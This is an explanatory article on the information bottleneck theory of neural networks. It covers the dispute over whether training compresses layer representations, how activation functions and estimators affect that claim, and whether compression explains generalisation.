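# The information bottleneck in neural network analysis: the dispute over compression and the use of retained information as a diagnostic

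## Mutual information, the bottleneck trade-off and the information plane

The information bottleneck is a principle from information theory for deciding how much of some data a summary should keep when the summary has a purpose, such as predicting a second variable. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) explains it with speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound recording, but it keeps all the information about the words. Identifying the speaker would require keeping quite different parts of the recording. Given the data and the variable to predict, the method looks for the most compact summary that still allows a good prediction.

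Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace the underlying optimisation problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who needed it for a different question in information theory. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky first used it as a theory of deep neural networks in 2015, when they proposed that the layers of a good network should form summaries of this kind. Researchers still disagree about whether the layers form such summaries.

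A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of simple units. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units in many small steps, so that the network's outputs on a set of examples come closer to the right answers, called targets. Below, X is the input, Y is the target and T is a layer's representation of the input, meaning all of that layer's activations for that input.

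### Entropy, mutual information and sufficient statistics

The entropy of X is the average uncertainty about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Entropies of independent variables add up, so three fair coins have 3 bits between them, the same as one draw from eight equally likely values.

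Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away when someone learns T:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

Here H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. The mutual information is zero if T is independent of X and equals H(X) if T determines X. It is symmetric, so it also equals H(T) − H(T|X). A deterministic network always gives the same representation for the same input. If its activations take discrete values, H(T|X) is therefore zero and I(X;T) equals H(T), the entropy of the layer.

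Any reversible recoding of T leaves its mutual information with X and Y unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, count this as an advantage because it lets them compare networks whose units respond to entirely different features. They also concede that it has a serious drawback. For example, scrambling the pixels of every photograph by one fixed rule preserves all the information about the labels, even if it makes them much harder to work out.

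A layer has no access to Y except through X. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then guarantees that I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y), and also at most I(X;T). The same reasoning applies from layer to layer. If each layer reads only the one before it, then

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …,

and the information about Y can likewise only stay level or drop. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, drew the practical consequence: once a layer has lost information about Y, no later layer can recover it.

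A representation T is a sufficient statistic of X for Y if it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The raw input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone is a weak requirement. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from every other sufficient statistic and has the smallest I(X;T) among them. When X takes finitely many values, we can construct one by grouping two inputs together exactly when they give the same probabilities for Y, and keeping only the group label. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes a minimal sufficient statistic as the ideal behind the bottleneck theory of deep learning, because it contains all the information needed to estimate the target and no other information.

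The recipe compresses nothing, though, if every photograph in a collection gives even slightly different probabilities for the label, because each one then gets its own group. The information bottleneck relaxes the ideal in two ways. It lets T depend on X partly at random, and it lets T lose some information about Y when keeping it would require retaining too much information about X.

### The objective and the curve of best trade-offs

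Tishby and colleagues posed the problem as a search over all possible mappings from X to T, random ones included, for the mapping that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β sets how many extra bits about the input the summary should keep, at most, to gain one more bit about the target. At β = 0, information about the target has no weight, and the best summary sends every input to the same point. As β grows, the best summary keeps finer detail, provided that the detail adds information about Y. The 1999 paper states that the trade-off has "no single right solution", and varying β explores the range of solutions.

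The information plane plots I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis, so every representation is a point on it. The highest attainable I(T;Y) at each value of I(X;T) forms the curve of best trade-offs. This curve never falls and never gets steeper as I(X;T) increases, so each additional bit about X adds at most as much information about Y as the one before. Where the curve bends smoothly, its slope at each point is 1/β, so each β corresponds to one point.

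A formula describes the best mapping at a given β:

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and Z makes the probabilities add to one. An input is most likely to go to the summary value t whose forecast of Y is closest to the input's own, after allowing for how common each t is. A larger β gives more weight to how closely the forecasts match. The forecasts p(y|t) depend in turn on which inputs go to which t, so the algorithm computes the forecasts from the current assignment, reassigns the inputs, and repeats.

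This works when X, Y and T take finitely many values and the joint distribution of X and Y is known. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that even then it is guaranteed to converge only locally. They think an exact solution is infeasible for complicated distributions, even numerically.

One continuous case, in which X and Y are jointly Gaussian, has an exact solution that illustrates the effect of β. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot an example with four input directions, along which knowing Y leaves 10, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the variance of X unexplained. Below β ≈ 1.11 the best T is pure noise. At that value the most predictable direction enters the representation, and the others follow at β = 2, 3.33 and 10. The trade-off curve stays smooth even though the directions enter one at a time.

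### A worked example with three bits

Let X be one of eight equally likely values, written as three binary digits from 000 to 111, and let Y be the first digit. Then H(X) is 3 bits, and both H(Y) and I(X;Y) are 1 bit. The table shows the positions of five representations on the information plane and their objective values at two settings of β, where lower values are better.

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
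|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of X | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First two digits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| First digit | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Second digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The representations in the top three rows are all sufficient statistics, and the first digit is the minimal one. The second digit is just as compact but useless for the task, so a small I(X;T) alone does not make a representation good.

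At β = 2, the best choice is to keep the first digit, which brings a penalty of 1 bit and a reward of 2. At β = 0.5, the penalty is still 1 bit but the reward is only half a bit, so the best choice is to keep nothing and output a constant. No other representation does better in either case because, by the data processing inequality, a representation contains at least as much information about X as about Y. Wu et al., in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, studied this collapse in general and found a sharp threshold in β, on one side of which a representation that ignores the input is the global optimum. In the three-digit example, the threshold is β = 1.

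### When the target is a function of the input

In this example, the curve of best trade-offs runs along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1) and then flat to (3,1). It lacks the smooth bend shown in most textbook pictures, so changing β does not move the solution gradually along the curve. Every β above 1 selects the first digit, every β below 1 selects the constant, and at exactly 1 all the points on the diagonal tie.

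Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that the rising part of the information bottleneck curve is a straight line whenever Y takes discrete values and is a function of X. Varying β then finds only the two ends of that line. The condition on Y is common because in most image classification datasets each image appears once, with one label, so the label is a function of the image within the training data.

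There are representations in between, but they are uninteresting. Suppose T equals the first digit half the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its point is (0.5, 0.5), which is on the curve and therefore optimal in the bottleneck sense. Kolchinsky and colleagues use a close variant of this construction to make their second objection. A useful half-compressed representation of animal photographs might merge the border collies with the golden retrievers, but one that copies the label and sometimes replaces it with a blank at random scores just as well on the bottleneck objective.

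They fix the problem with β by squaring the penalty on information about the input, maximising I(T;Y) − w·I(X;T)² for some weight w. With w = 1 in the three-digit example, the constant and the first digit both score 0, while the half-time copy scores highest, at 0.25. Other weights select other points on the slope.

They also tested both versions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using a network with a noisy two-unit layer as T. The ordinary objective produced only three outcomes: no compression, ten tight clusters with one per digit, or a single cluster holding everything. The squared version produced ten, six, three or one clusters, depending on the weight. The groupings had little meaning. One three-cluster solution gave the 1s and the 7s a cluster each and put the other eight digits together, and other runs at the same weight grouped the digits differently. Squaring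 therefore makes it possible to find intermediate points on the curve, but the solutions there are still uninteresting.

A third result in the same paper is that when a network with several layers classifies every training example correctly, all its layers lie on the flat part of the curve. The network's output determines Y, so by the data processing inequality every earlier layer must also hold the full H(Y). The layers can differ in how much they retain about X, as the points (3,1), (2,1) and (1,1) do, but none can trade prediction for compression.

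Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported layers spread along a genuine trade-off, and restricted their analysis to targets with some randomness. The randomness in their main task was slight, since the input supplied about 0.99 bits of information about a label of roughly 1 bit. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the three caveats they raised still hold approximately when Y is close to being a function of X, so adding a little noise to the labels only partly avoids them.

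### The three questions in dispute

Tishby and Zaslavsky first placed the layers of a network on the information plane, as a hypothetical path from the raw input towards the output. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then plotted the plane from experiments, with one point per layer at successive stages of training. They reported that layers first gain information about Y, then lose information about X for most of training. Researchers have since disagreed on three questions.

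One question is whether I(X;T) can be measured in a real network. With eight inputs, it can be calculated by counting. With images and wide layers, it has to be estimated, and in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) still cite the estimator's heavy influence on the results as a reason to measure something else. In many deterministic networks with continuous inputs, the true value is infinite even when the estimate is finite.

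Another question is whether I(X;T) falls during training at all. Geiger's review found that some experiments showed a fall, some showed none and many gave inconsistent results. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) also describes the evidence as inconclusive before adding its own. The answer depends on the first question, since a falling estimate is evidence of lost information only if the estimate follows the true quantity.

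The last question is whether such a fall explains generalisation, the ability of a trained network to do well on inputs it has not seen. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that compression is necessary for generalisation, because a finite sample gives much better estimates of the statistics of a simple representation than of a complex one. However, a network's position on the information plane does not show whether it generalises. A network could memorise the label of every training image and output nothing else. Measured on the training images, its representation would sit at the ideal corner of the plane, with maximal I(T;Y) and no superfluous information about X, but it would be useless on new images. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites this kind of memorising encoder as a known failure of the classical criterion, which ignores how much the encoder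 itself depends on the training data. The paper treats as open the question of which notion of compression, if any, explains why large networks generalise.

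## The claim that networks first fit and then compress

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that each layer of a good network should keep as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the layer below. The error rate measures only the network's output, but researchers can compare any layer with the bottleneck curve, which shows the best possible trade-offs between these two goals. Moving deeper into the network should then resemble lowering β, with each layer discarding more detail than the last.

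Tishby and Zaslavsky ran no experiments, and saw "no reason to believe" that existing training methods would reach the best point on the information bottleneck curve. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that ordinary training came very close to the curve after a long phase of compression, although the training objective did not include compression. In September 2017, Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* reported that AI researchers were widely sharing a video of Tishby presenting the evidence at a conference in Berlin.

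### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough to enumerate every input. Each input X was a string of 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The yes-or-no label Y depended only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. These properties sort the patterns into 64 groups, and knowing the group predicts the label as well as knowing the exact pattern. Since it takes at most 6 bits to identify one of 64 groups, a layer could discard at least half of the 12 bits about X without losing any information about Y.

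The network had up to seven layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Its hidden units used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and levels off at both ends. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each small change to the weights (connection strengths) from a small random batch of examples. The training objective had no term that rewarded compression or penalised large weights.

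To measure information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded the bin of every unit for every pattern. Two patterns count as the same in a layer if each of its units falls in the same bin for both. The estimate of I(X;T) is 12 bits if the layer keeps all 4,096 patterns distinct and 11 bits if it merges them in pairs. The calculation covered all 4,096 patterns, including those outside the training sample. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times with new random starting weights and new training samples.

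### What the information plane showed

Training ran for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. At the start, with random weights, the first layers kept most of the information about both X and Y, while the deeper layers had lost much of the information about Y. I(T;Y) rose over the first few hundred epochs. Near epoch 350, the paths on the information plane bent to the left, and I(X;T) then fell slowly until the end of training. When the network trained on 85 per cent of the patterns, I(T;Y) mostly kept rising during this second phase. On this account, compression took up well over nine-tenths of training.

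The deeper, narrower layers compressed fastest. A first hidden layer of 12 units stayed in the upper right corner of the information plane and lost no information about X or Y. However, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also wrote that all their hidden layers compress given enough epochs.

The 50 networks had different weights, yet their layers followed similar paths and ended at nearby points, which made the pattern look like a property of the training method. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also checked how close the final layers were to the optimum. For each layer, they looked for the β at which the best possible mapping from inputs was closest to the layer's actual mapping. Five layers were very close to the theoretical curve, and β fell with depth, as the 2015 paper had proposed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same two phases with a rule that lacked the rotational symmetry.

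When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, about 205 examples, the fitting phase looked much the same, but the layers then lost information about Y along with information about X. They attributed this overfitting largely to the compression phase and noted that stopping training early would avoid it. Compression was therefore harmful in one of their own conditions, so a fall in I(X;T) does not by itself predict better generalisation. With larger samples, the middle layers kept more information about X because more of its details were relevant.

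The favourable condition, training on 85 per cent of all possible inputs, was also a weak test of generalisation. It left only about 614 inputs unseen, so the plotted I(T;Y) mostly reflects patterns from the training set.

### Gradient noise as the proposed cause

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for the cause of compression in the gradients, the estimates of how the error changes with each weight. Every batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. Early in training, in what they called the drift phase, the average gradient is much larger than the differences between batches, so the weights move steadily in one direction. In the diffusion phase, once the training error is small, the average gradient is tiny and the differences between batches dominate, so the weights wander almost at random. The switch came near epoch 350, at the same time as the bend in the paths.

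Later batches push the weights back whenever the error rises, so the weights can move freely only in directions that hardly affect the error. Movement in those directions should scramble the network's response to details that are irrelevant to the label. This random process settles into the most spread-out distribution of weights that the training error allows. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this also maximises H(X|T), and that I(X;T) must therefore fall, since H(X) is fixed.

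The 2017 paper asserts the step from spread-out weights to lost information without deriving it. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in his doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, supplied a derivation for very wide layers. (The 2017 paper spells his name differently.) He split the weights into their values at the end of the drift phase and the wandering accumulated since. The derivation treats the contribution of the old values as a signal and that of the wandering as Gaussian noise. In each direction, the information that passes to the next layer is then at most

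½ log(1 + A/λ),

where A is the strength of the signal and λ the strength of the noise. In irrelevant directions λ grows with time and the limit falls, whatever activation function the units use. However, a network has one fixed set of weights at any given moment. The accumulated wandering changes a given input's representation in the same way every time, so it can carry information about the input itself, and it is doubtful that it acts as noise.

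Shwartz-Ziv also experimented with larger tasks. In a tanh network trained on the MNIST digits, the binned estimate of I(X;T) fell after the gradients switched from drift to diffusion. When he varied the batch size, the start of compression shifted roughly linearly with the gradient switch. This supports a connection between them, but the timing of both could depend on when the training error levels off. For a 32-layer network trained on colour photographs, he found the gradient switch and a fall in the theoretical limit, but did not measure the information itself.

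Some researchers who are cautious about the rest of the theory still use the gradient switch. *Learning in PINNs* (2024), a study of networks that learn to satisfy physical equations, uses the fitting and diffusion phases but acknowledges that compression is disputed.

### Why extra layers would help

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the same mechanism to explain the effect of depth. They trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80 per cent of the patterns. The network with one hidden layer had still not reached a high I(T;Y) after 10,000 epochs, while the output layer of the network with six held all the relevant information within 400 epochs.

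In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so the time needed to remove information grows exponentially with the amount removed. Splitting the removal between layers therefore takes much less time. If each additional bit doubles the time, one layer would need 2⁶ = 64 units of time to remove 6 bits, whereas three layers removing 2 bits each would need 3 × 2² = 12, even if they worked one after another.

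The thesis replaced this with a more cautious estimate that K layers speed up training by a factor of at least K². The fit to the sphere task gave an exponent of about 1.8, slightly below the predicted minimum of 2. The timing is a bigger problem, because the six-layer network had all the relevant information by epoch 400, about when the diffusion phase starts. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from faster fitting, which the argument about diffusion does not explain.

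### From compression to generalisation

Tishby and Zaslavsky based their claim that compression is necessary on an earlier result about estimation. If T can take K values, the error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples is at most of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. They replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;T), the effective number of values of T. In a November 2017 lecture, Tishby (2017) announced the input-compression bound, which limits the prediction error directly.

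The derivation begins with a standard argument. Take one fixed rule for predicting labels, and test it on m independent examples with an error measure between 0 and 1. The chance that its average error on the examples differs from its true error by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2ε²m). Training selects one rule from a set of |H| rules, so a guarantee has to cover all of them, and the chances add up to at most 2|H|exp(−2ε²m). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

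ε² ≤ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m.

Tishby, Zaslavsky and Schwartz-Ziv (2018), in the lecture slides *The Information Theory of Deep Learning*, then use the representation to count the possible rules. Each of N possible inputs can be labeled yes or no, so there are 2^N rules. If a layer merges the inputs into |T| groups, any rule based on that layer must give every input in a group the same label. This leaves 2^|T| rules, so ln|H|, the natural log of their number, is at most |T|.

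The number of groups follows from information theory. When inputs are very large, nearly all the probability falls on about 2 to the power H(X) "typical" inputs, all roughly equally likely. Each group contains about 2 to the power H(X|T) of them. Dividing one by the other leaves 2 to the power I(X;T) groups, and the bound becomes

ε² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m.

Removing one bit from the representation halves the main term, just as doubling the number of training examples would. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), a review for physicists, repeated this equivalence as an implication of the theory.

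The sphere task illustrates the size of the gap the formula allows between training error and true error, although the task's inputs are far too small for the derivation to apply strictly. With 3,482 training examples and 95 per cent confidence, the allowed gap is 0.77 for a layer that keeps all 12 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because the error cannot exceed 1. For a layer that keeps 6 bits, it is 0.10. The formula limits only the gap, and the limit is also low for a layer that outputs a constant, so the theory also requires a high I(T;Y).

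### What the bound assumes

The thesis requires large inputs whose probability breaks down into many local factors, so that each part depends directly on only a few others. Tishby and colleagues considered this reasonable for images, speech and text. The thesis also requires label probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1. A stronger prediction in the slides is that deep learning cannot work for completely deterministic rules unless the inputs have some additional structure.

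The most damaging assumption is that the grouping of inputs is fixed independently of the training examples. A deep network learns its grouping from those examples, so a valid guarantee would have to cover every grouping it might have learned. For example, take the network from the previous section that memorises its training labels. With two classes, its representation holds at most 1 bit about X, so the formula implies almost no generalisation gap, yet the network fails on new images.

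Shwartz-Ziv acknowledged that a learned grouping could lead to considerable overfitting, but argued that the diffusion phase prevents it and that stochastic gradient descent almost never reaches the vast majority of possible groupings. If so, the explanation of generalisation depends on an unproved property of the training method, and the bound contributes much less. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, showed that a bound based on input compression no longer holds once the representation is learned from the data. They concluded that such arguments cannot by themselves explain generalisation in deep networks.

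### Three claims to test separately

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy distinguish what the 2017 paper observed from its heuristic arguments, among which they include the causal link between compression and generalisation. The theory combines three claims, and any of them could fail without the ones before it:

- Training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. Researchers can check this with other networks, activation functions and ways of estimating information.
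- Gradient noise causes the compression. Computing each step from the whole training set removes the differences between batches, so I(X;T) should then stop falling.
- Compression causes generalisation. Networks that generalise without compressing, or compress without generalising, would count against this.

Saxe and colleagues (2018) tested all three claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* and concluded that none holds in general. One reason was that they saw no compression in networks with ReLU, a common activation function that does not level off for large inputs.

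In the 2018 slides, Tishby and colleagues rejected the ReLU result and presented information planes for a ReLU network trained on MNIST. But they accepted that networks can generalise well without apparent compression in their layers, and that training without gradient noise can succeed, given unlimited time. They now said that the noise speeds up training and reduces the number of examples needed, which is a weaker claim than the 2015 one that compression is necessary.

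## The objection that compression comes from the activation function

Saxe and colleagues presented their objections at a machine learning conference in 2018 and published an updated version in a physics journal, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019). They first reran the 2017 experiment with code that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby supplied, and again saw the estimate of I(X;T) rise and then fall. But they argued that the fall comes mainly from the shape of the tanh function, combined with the way information is measured.

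### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Tanh levels off, or saturates, at both ends. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so it saturates on one side only.

Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and kept the task the same. Because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, the researchers trained the network first, found the largest activation reached during training, and divided the whole range into 100 equal bins. The estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer compressed, and its two units use a function that saturates at both ends. Both the tanh and ReLU networks did well on patterns outside the training set.

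They repeated the comparison on the MNIST digits, using hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. They used a kernel density estimator, which adds imaginary Gaussian noise to every representation and treats two inputs as partly indistinguishable if their noisy representations overlap. Again the tanh layers compressed and the hidden ReLU layers did not. The calculation required a lot of computing, so these results come from a single training run for each network.

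On the original task, the softsign activation function, which saturates at both ends but more gradually than tanh, gave modest compression. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, gave none. With a third estimator, which uses the distances between neighbouring representations, several tanh layers again showed compression and the ReLU layers showed none.

### One neuron with growing weights

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a single hidden neuron that multiplies its input by a weight w and applies the activation function. Their input was Gaussian, but eight equally likely inputs show the same effect with simpler arithmetic. Here X is ±0.25, ±0.5, ±1 or ±2, so H(X) is 3 bits, and the neuron's output tanh(wX) is sorted into bins 0.25 wide.

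At w = 0.1, all the outputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The four positive ones share one bin and the four negative ones share another, so the estimate of I(X;T) is 1 bit. At w = 1, the positive outputs are about 0.24, 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. The first two get a bin each, and the other two share the bin from 0.75 to 1. The negative side is a mirror image, so four bins have probability 1/8 and two have probability 1/4. The estimate is

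4 × (1/8) × 3 + 2 × (1/4) × 2 = 2.5 bits.

At w = 10, every positive output is above 0.98 and falls in the top bin, and every negative output falls in the bottom bin, so the estimate is back to 1 bit.

| Neuron and bins | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 | Information the neuron keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, equal bins for the output | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| ReLU, equal bins for the output | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
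| tanh, equal bins for wX | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The tanh neuron gives eight different outputs at each of the three weights, so it always keeps the full 3 bits. Growing weights alone make the estimate rise and then fall, even though the neuron has learned no task and lost no information. The ReLU neuron does lose information, because it turns all four negative inputs into zero, yet its estimate never falls. With Gaussian inputs, the ReLU estimate keeps growing with w, because there are infinitely many positive inputs to separate.

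Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its input, and training has to increase the weights. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the weights grew in the networks they trained, and that the outputs of the last three tanh layers ended up in the extreme bins. Saturation is another possible explanation for why training slows during the compression phase, because saturated units pass very small gradients back to earlier layers.

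In another test, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table, they spaced the bins equally along the input to each unit, which makes the output bins very narrow where tanh saturates. With these bins, most layers of the same tanh network no longer showed compression. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision allowed, most layers stayed at 12 bits, the maximum for 4,096 patterns. Only the smallest layers near the output lost any information, at the very end of training, when saturation had become strong enough to make some outputs identical at that precision. So in most layers, the patterns that seemed to merge in the 2017 experiment were still distinct.

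### The reply that the estimates were poor

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed the binning of the ReLU networks on the 2018 conference's public review page, as *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) notes. According to *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs* (Noshad, Zeng and Hero, 2018), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that Saxe and colleagues had missed the compression because they estimated mutual information poorly.

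Saxe and colleagues replied that a better estimator would not settle the matter. Since the true I(X;T) is generally infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs, any finite value depends on an assumption about bins or noise that are not part of the network. To separate this assumption from errors of estimation, they turned to linear networks, whose units output a weighted sum with no activation function. If the inputs are Gaussian and we assume Gaussian noise in the hidden layer, the information has an exact formula. For one unit, with input and noise both of variance 1, it is

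I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²).

Saxe and colleagues generated data with a fixed "teacher" network, which had random weights and a noisy output, and trained a linear "student" network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units to imitate it. I(X;T) did not fall during training, and the student still predicted new examples well. Poor estimation cannot explain this result. But the test was limited, because all directions of the input varied equally and the network had little to gain by discarding some of them. They acknowledged that real tasks may differ in this respect, which they had not investigated.

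The formula also shows that I(X;T) depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the weight into a hidden unit is 3, and we divide it by ten and multiply the weight out of the unit by ten, the network still gives the same output for every input, so it generalises exactly as before. But I(X;T) drops from 1.66 bits to 0.06, because the unit's activation is now small compared with the assumed noise.

Still, the criticism of the ReLU bins had some merit. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations in a ReLU network could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If the bins cover one range for the whole network, all the activations of a layer with small values can fall in the lowest bin. They therefore set new bins for every layer and epoch, each holding the same number of distinct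 activation values. As an alternative, they used a kernel density estimator and scaled its noise to the layer's largest activation.

Such bins scale with the activations. In the one-neuron example, the ReLU estimate would be the same at every w, so growing weights alone could not change it.

Chelombiev and colleagues trained 50 ReLU networks on the 2017 task from different starting weights. Some compressed, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers hardly moved on the information plane. Compression sometimes came at the start of training, before any fitting. The average over all 50 showed no distinct fitting or compression phase. Tanh networks still compressed the most, but networks using ELU, Swish or centred softplus, which have no upper limit, also compressed on average. The estimate can therefore fall without saturation at both ends.

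They found much stronger compression in ReLU networks when they added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that helps prevent overfitting. The compression appeared late in training, as in tanh networks, and was clear even in the average over 50 networks. Geiger suggests that weight decay may make many ReLU units inactive. A unit that outputs zero for every input carries no information, so some of this compression could be real. Saxe and colleagues wrote in the 2018 version of their paper that ReLU "does not exhibit a compression phase", and added "under standard training procedures" in the 2019 version.

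Noshad and colleagues used a new estimator, EDGE, to re-examine the MNIST network that Saxe and colleagues had studied. EDGE sorts inputs and representations into buckets, repeats this for several bucket sizes, and combines the results so that the main errors cancel. Averaged over 20 sets of starting weights, all the hidden layers compressed to some degree, with both ReLU and tanh. Noshad and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the inaccuracy of the earlier kernel method, whose upper bound was sometimes twice its lower bound.

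However, their proof that EDGE is accurate assumes that the dependence between the two variables stays within a fixed limit. A deterministic layer with continuous inputs violates this assumption, and the estimate has no finite true value to approach. They also trained the network with Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent, so the estimator was not the only change. Their experiment shows that an estimate can fall in a ReLU network, but not that the network loses information.

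### Tasks with irrelevant inputs

If some inputs are pure noise, a network has to ignore them to generalise well. Saxe and colleagues tested this with another linear student and teacher. Only 30 of the 100 inputs affected the teacher's output. The total I(X;T) showed no compression during training. When they measured the two groups separately, information about the relevant inputs rose strongly, while information about the irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell.

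This is an important concession to the bottleneck theory, because the network did discard irrelevant information. But it did so while it was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate compression phase afterwards. The loss was not visible in the information plane, which plots only the total information retained about the input.

In a different task of this kind, the total itself fell. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues used a formula from statistical physics to calculate information in layers of up to 1,000 units, assuming a very small amount of noise. The formula requires weights that stay close to random in certain ways, so they trained only part of each weight matrix.

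They first tested the effect of larger weights in untrained networks with 1,000 units per layer. They replaced tanh with hardtanh, which is a straight line between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range. As they scaled up the random weights, the entropy of the hardtanh layers rose and then fell, while the entropy of the ReLU layers only rose. This matches the one-neuron argument, but in much larger networks and with entropy estimated without binning.

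They then trained networks on inputs of 500 numbers, generated from 100 hidden random numbers. The label depended only on whether the first hidden number was positive, so the other 99 were irrelevant. With both ReLU and hardtanh, I(X;T) fell in all the hidden layers for most of training, sometimes after a short rise. Both networks classified more than 99 per cent of new examples correctly.

The calculation used no bins, and ReLU does not saturate at both ends, so Saxe and colleagues' explanation for tanh does not cover this case. The result is the best evidence in the exchange that ReLU networks can compress, although it comes from networks with restricted weights and still depends on assumed noise. It may differ from the linear student's result because the tasks had different shares of irrelevant information. In the student's task, 30 of the 100 inputs mattered.

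On this evidence, whether training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase depends on the activation function, the starting weights, weight decay and the task. The original claim was too general, but so was the first version of the objection, that ReLU networks do not compress. Spiridonov and colleagues still cited results on both sides when they summarised the dispute in October 2026. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculated the information exactly in networks with rounded activations. It found no compression in hidden ReLU layers, and in tanh networks it found compression only in the last hidden layer. The one-neuron argument still holds for the evidence from 2017. A falling binned estimate in a tanh network does not show that the network has learned to discard anything.

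### Training without gradient noise

To test whether gradient noise causes compression, Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with stochastic gradient descent and then without the noise, computing each step from the whole training set. The tanh networks compressed robustly under both methods, and the ReLU networks' information planes looked much the same under both.

They also found the switch from drift to diffusion in tanh networks and in ReLU and linear networks that did not compress, including a linear network with a single hidden neuron. The weight into that neuron grew during training, so under the assumed noise I(X;T) could only rise.

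We should expect the switch whenever training approaches a minimum, whether or not the layers compress. The weights start small, and at first nearly every example pushes them in the same direction. Near the minimum of the training error, the average push approaches zero by definition, but individual examples still push in different directions.

Saxe and colleagues also objected to the theoretical argument. Diffusion may spread the weights as widely as the training error allows, but this spread is across training runs. H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input within one trained network, and there is no general reason why weights from a single run should maximise it.

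After this exchange, the claim that gradient noise causes compression is the weakest of the three. At least in these small networks, compression occurs without the noise, and the switch occurs without compression. The training method may still affect how much compression occurs. Geiger cites an experiment in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than Adam did, but Adam usually uses random batches too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

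### Generalisation with and without compression

Saxe and colleagues found networks with all four combinations of compression and generalisation:

| Estimate of I(X;T) | Does well on new examples | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Tanh network on the 2017 task | Tanh network trained on 30 per cent of the patterns |
| Does not fall | ReLU network on the 2017 task | Linear network with 100 inputs and 100 training examples |

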